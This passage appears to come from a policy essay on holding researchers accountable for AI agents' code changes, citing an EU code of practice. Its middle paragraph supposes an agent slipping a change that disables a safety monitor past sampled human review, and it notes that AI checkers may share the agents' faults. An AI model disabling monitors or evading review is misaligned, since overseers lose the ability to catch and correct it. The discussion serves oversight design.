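The European code already requires something close to this for risk in general. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies must make specific people responsible for overseeing risks, managing them, supporting and monitoring that work, and checking independently that it is effective. They must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power. Otherwise, a company could blame a junior employee who had no means of stopping the agents.

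The amount of work is a serious objection to making researchers answer for what their AI agents do. Suppose a researcher answers for agents that make 300 changes to a company's software each day, and each change takes her ten minutes to check. Checking them all would take 50 hours. If she checked 40 at random, she would have only a 13% chance of finding a single change that switched off a safety monitor, so her signature would mean very little. The company would have to limit how much work one person may approve, which would slow the research, or use other AI systems to pick out the riskiest changes. Those systems might share the faults of the agents they check.

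Companies could also train their models to refuse work that the researchers' code of conduct forbids. An agent asked to start a training run early would then object, as a conscientious engineer should, and a manager could not get around the refusal by switching to another copy of the model. But someone would have to verify that the model follows the code of conduct before trusting it to do the research.
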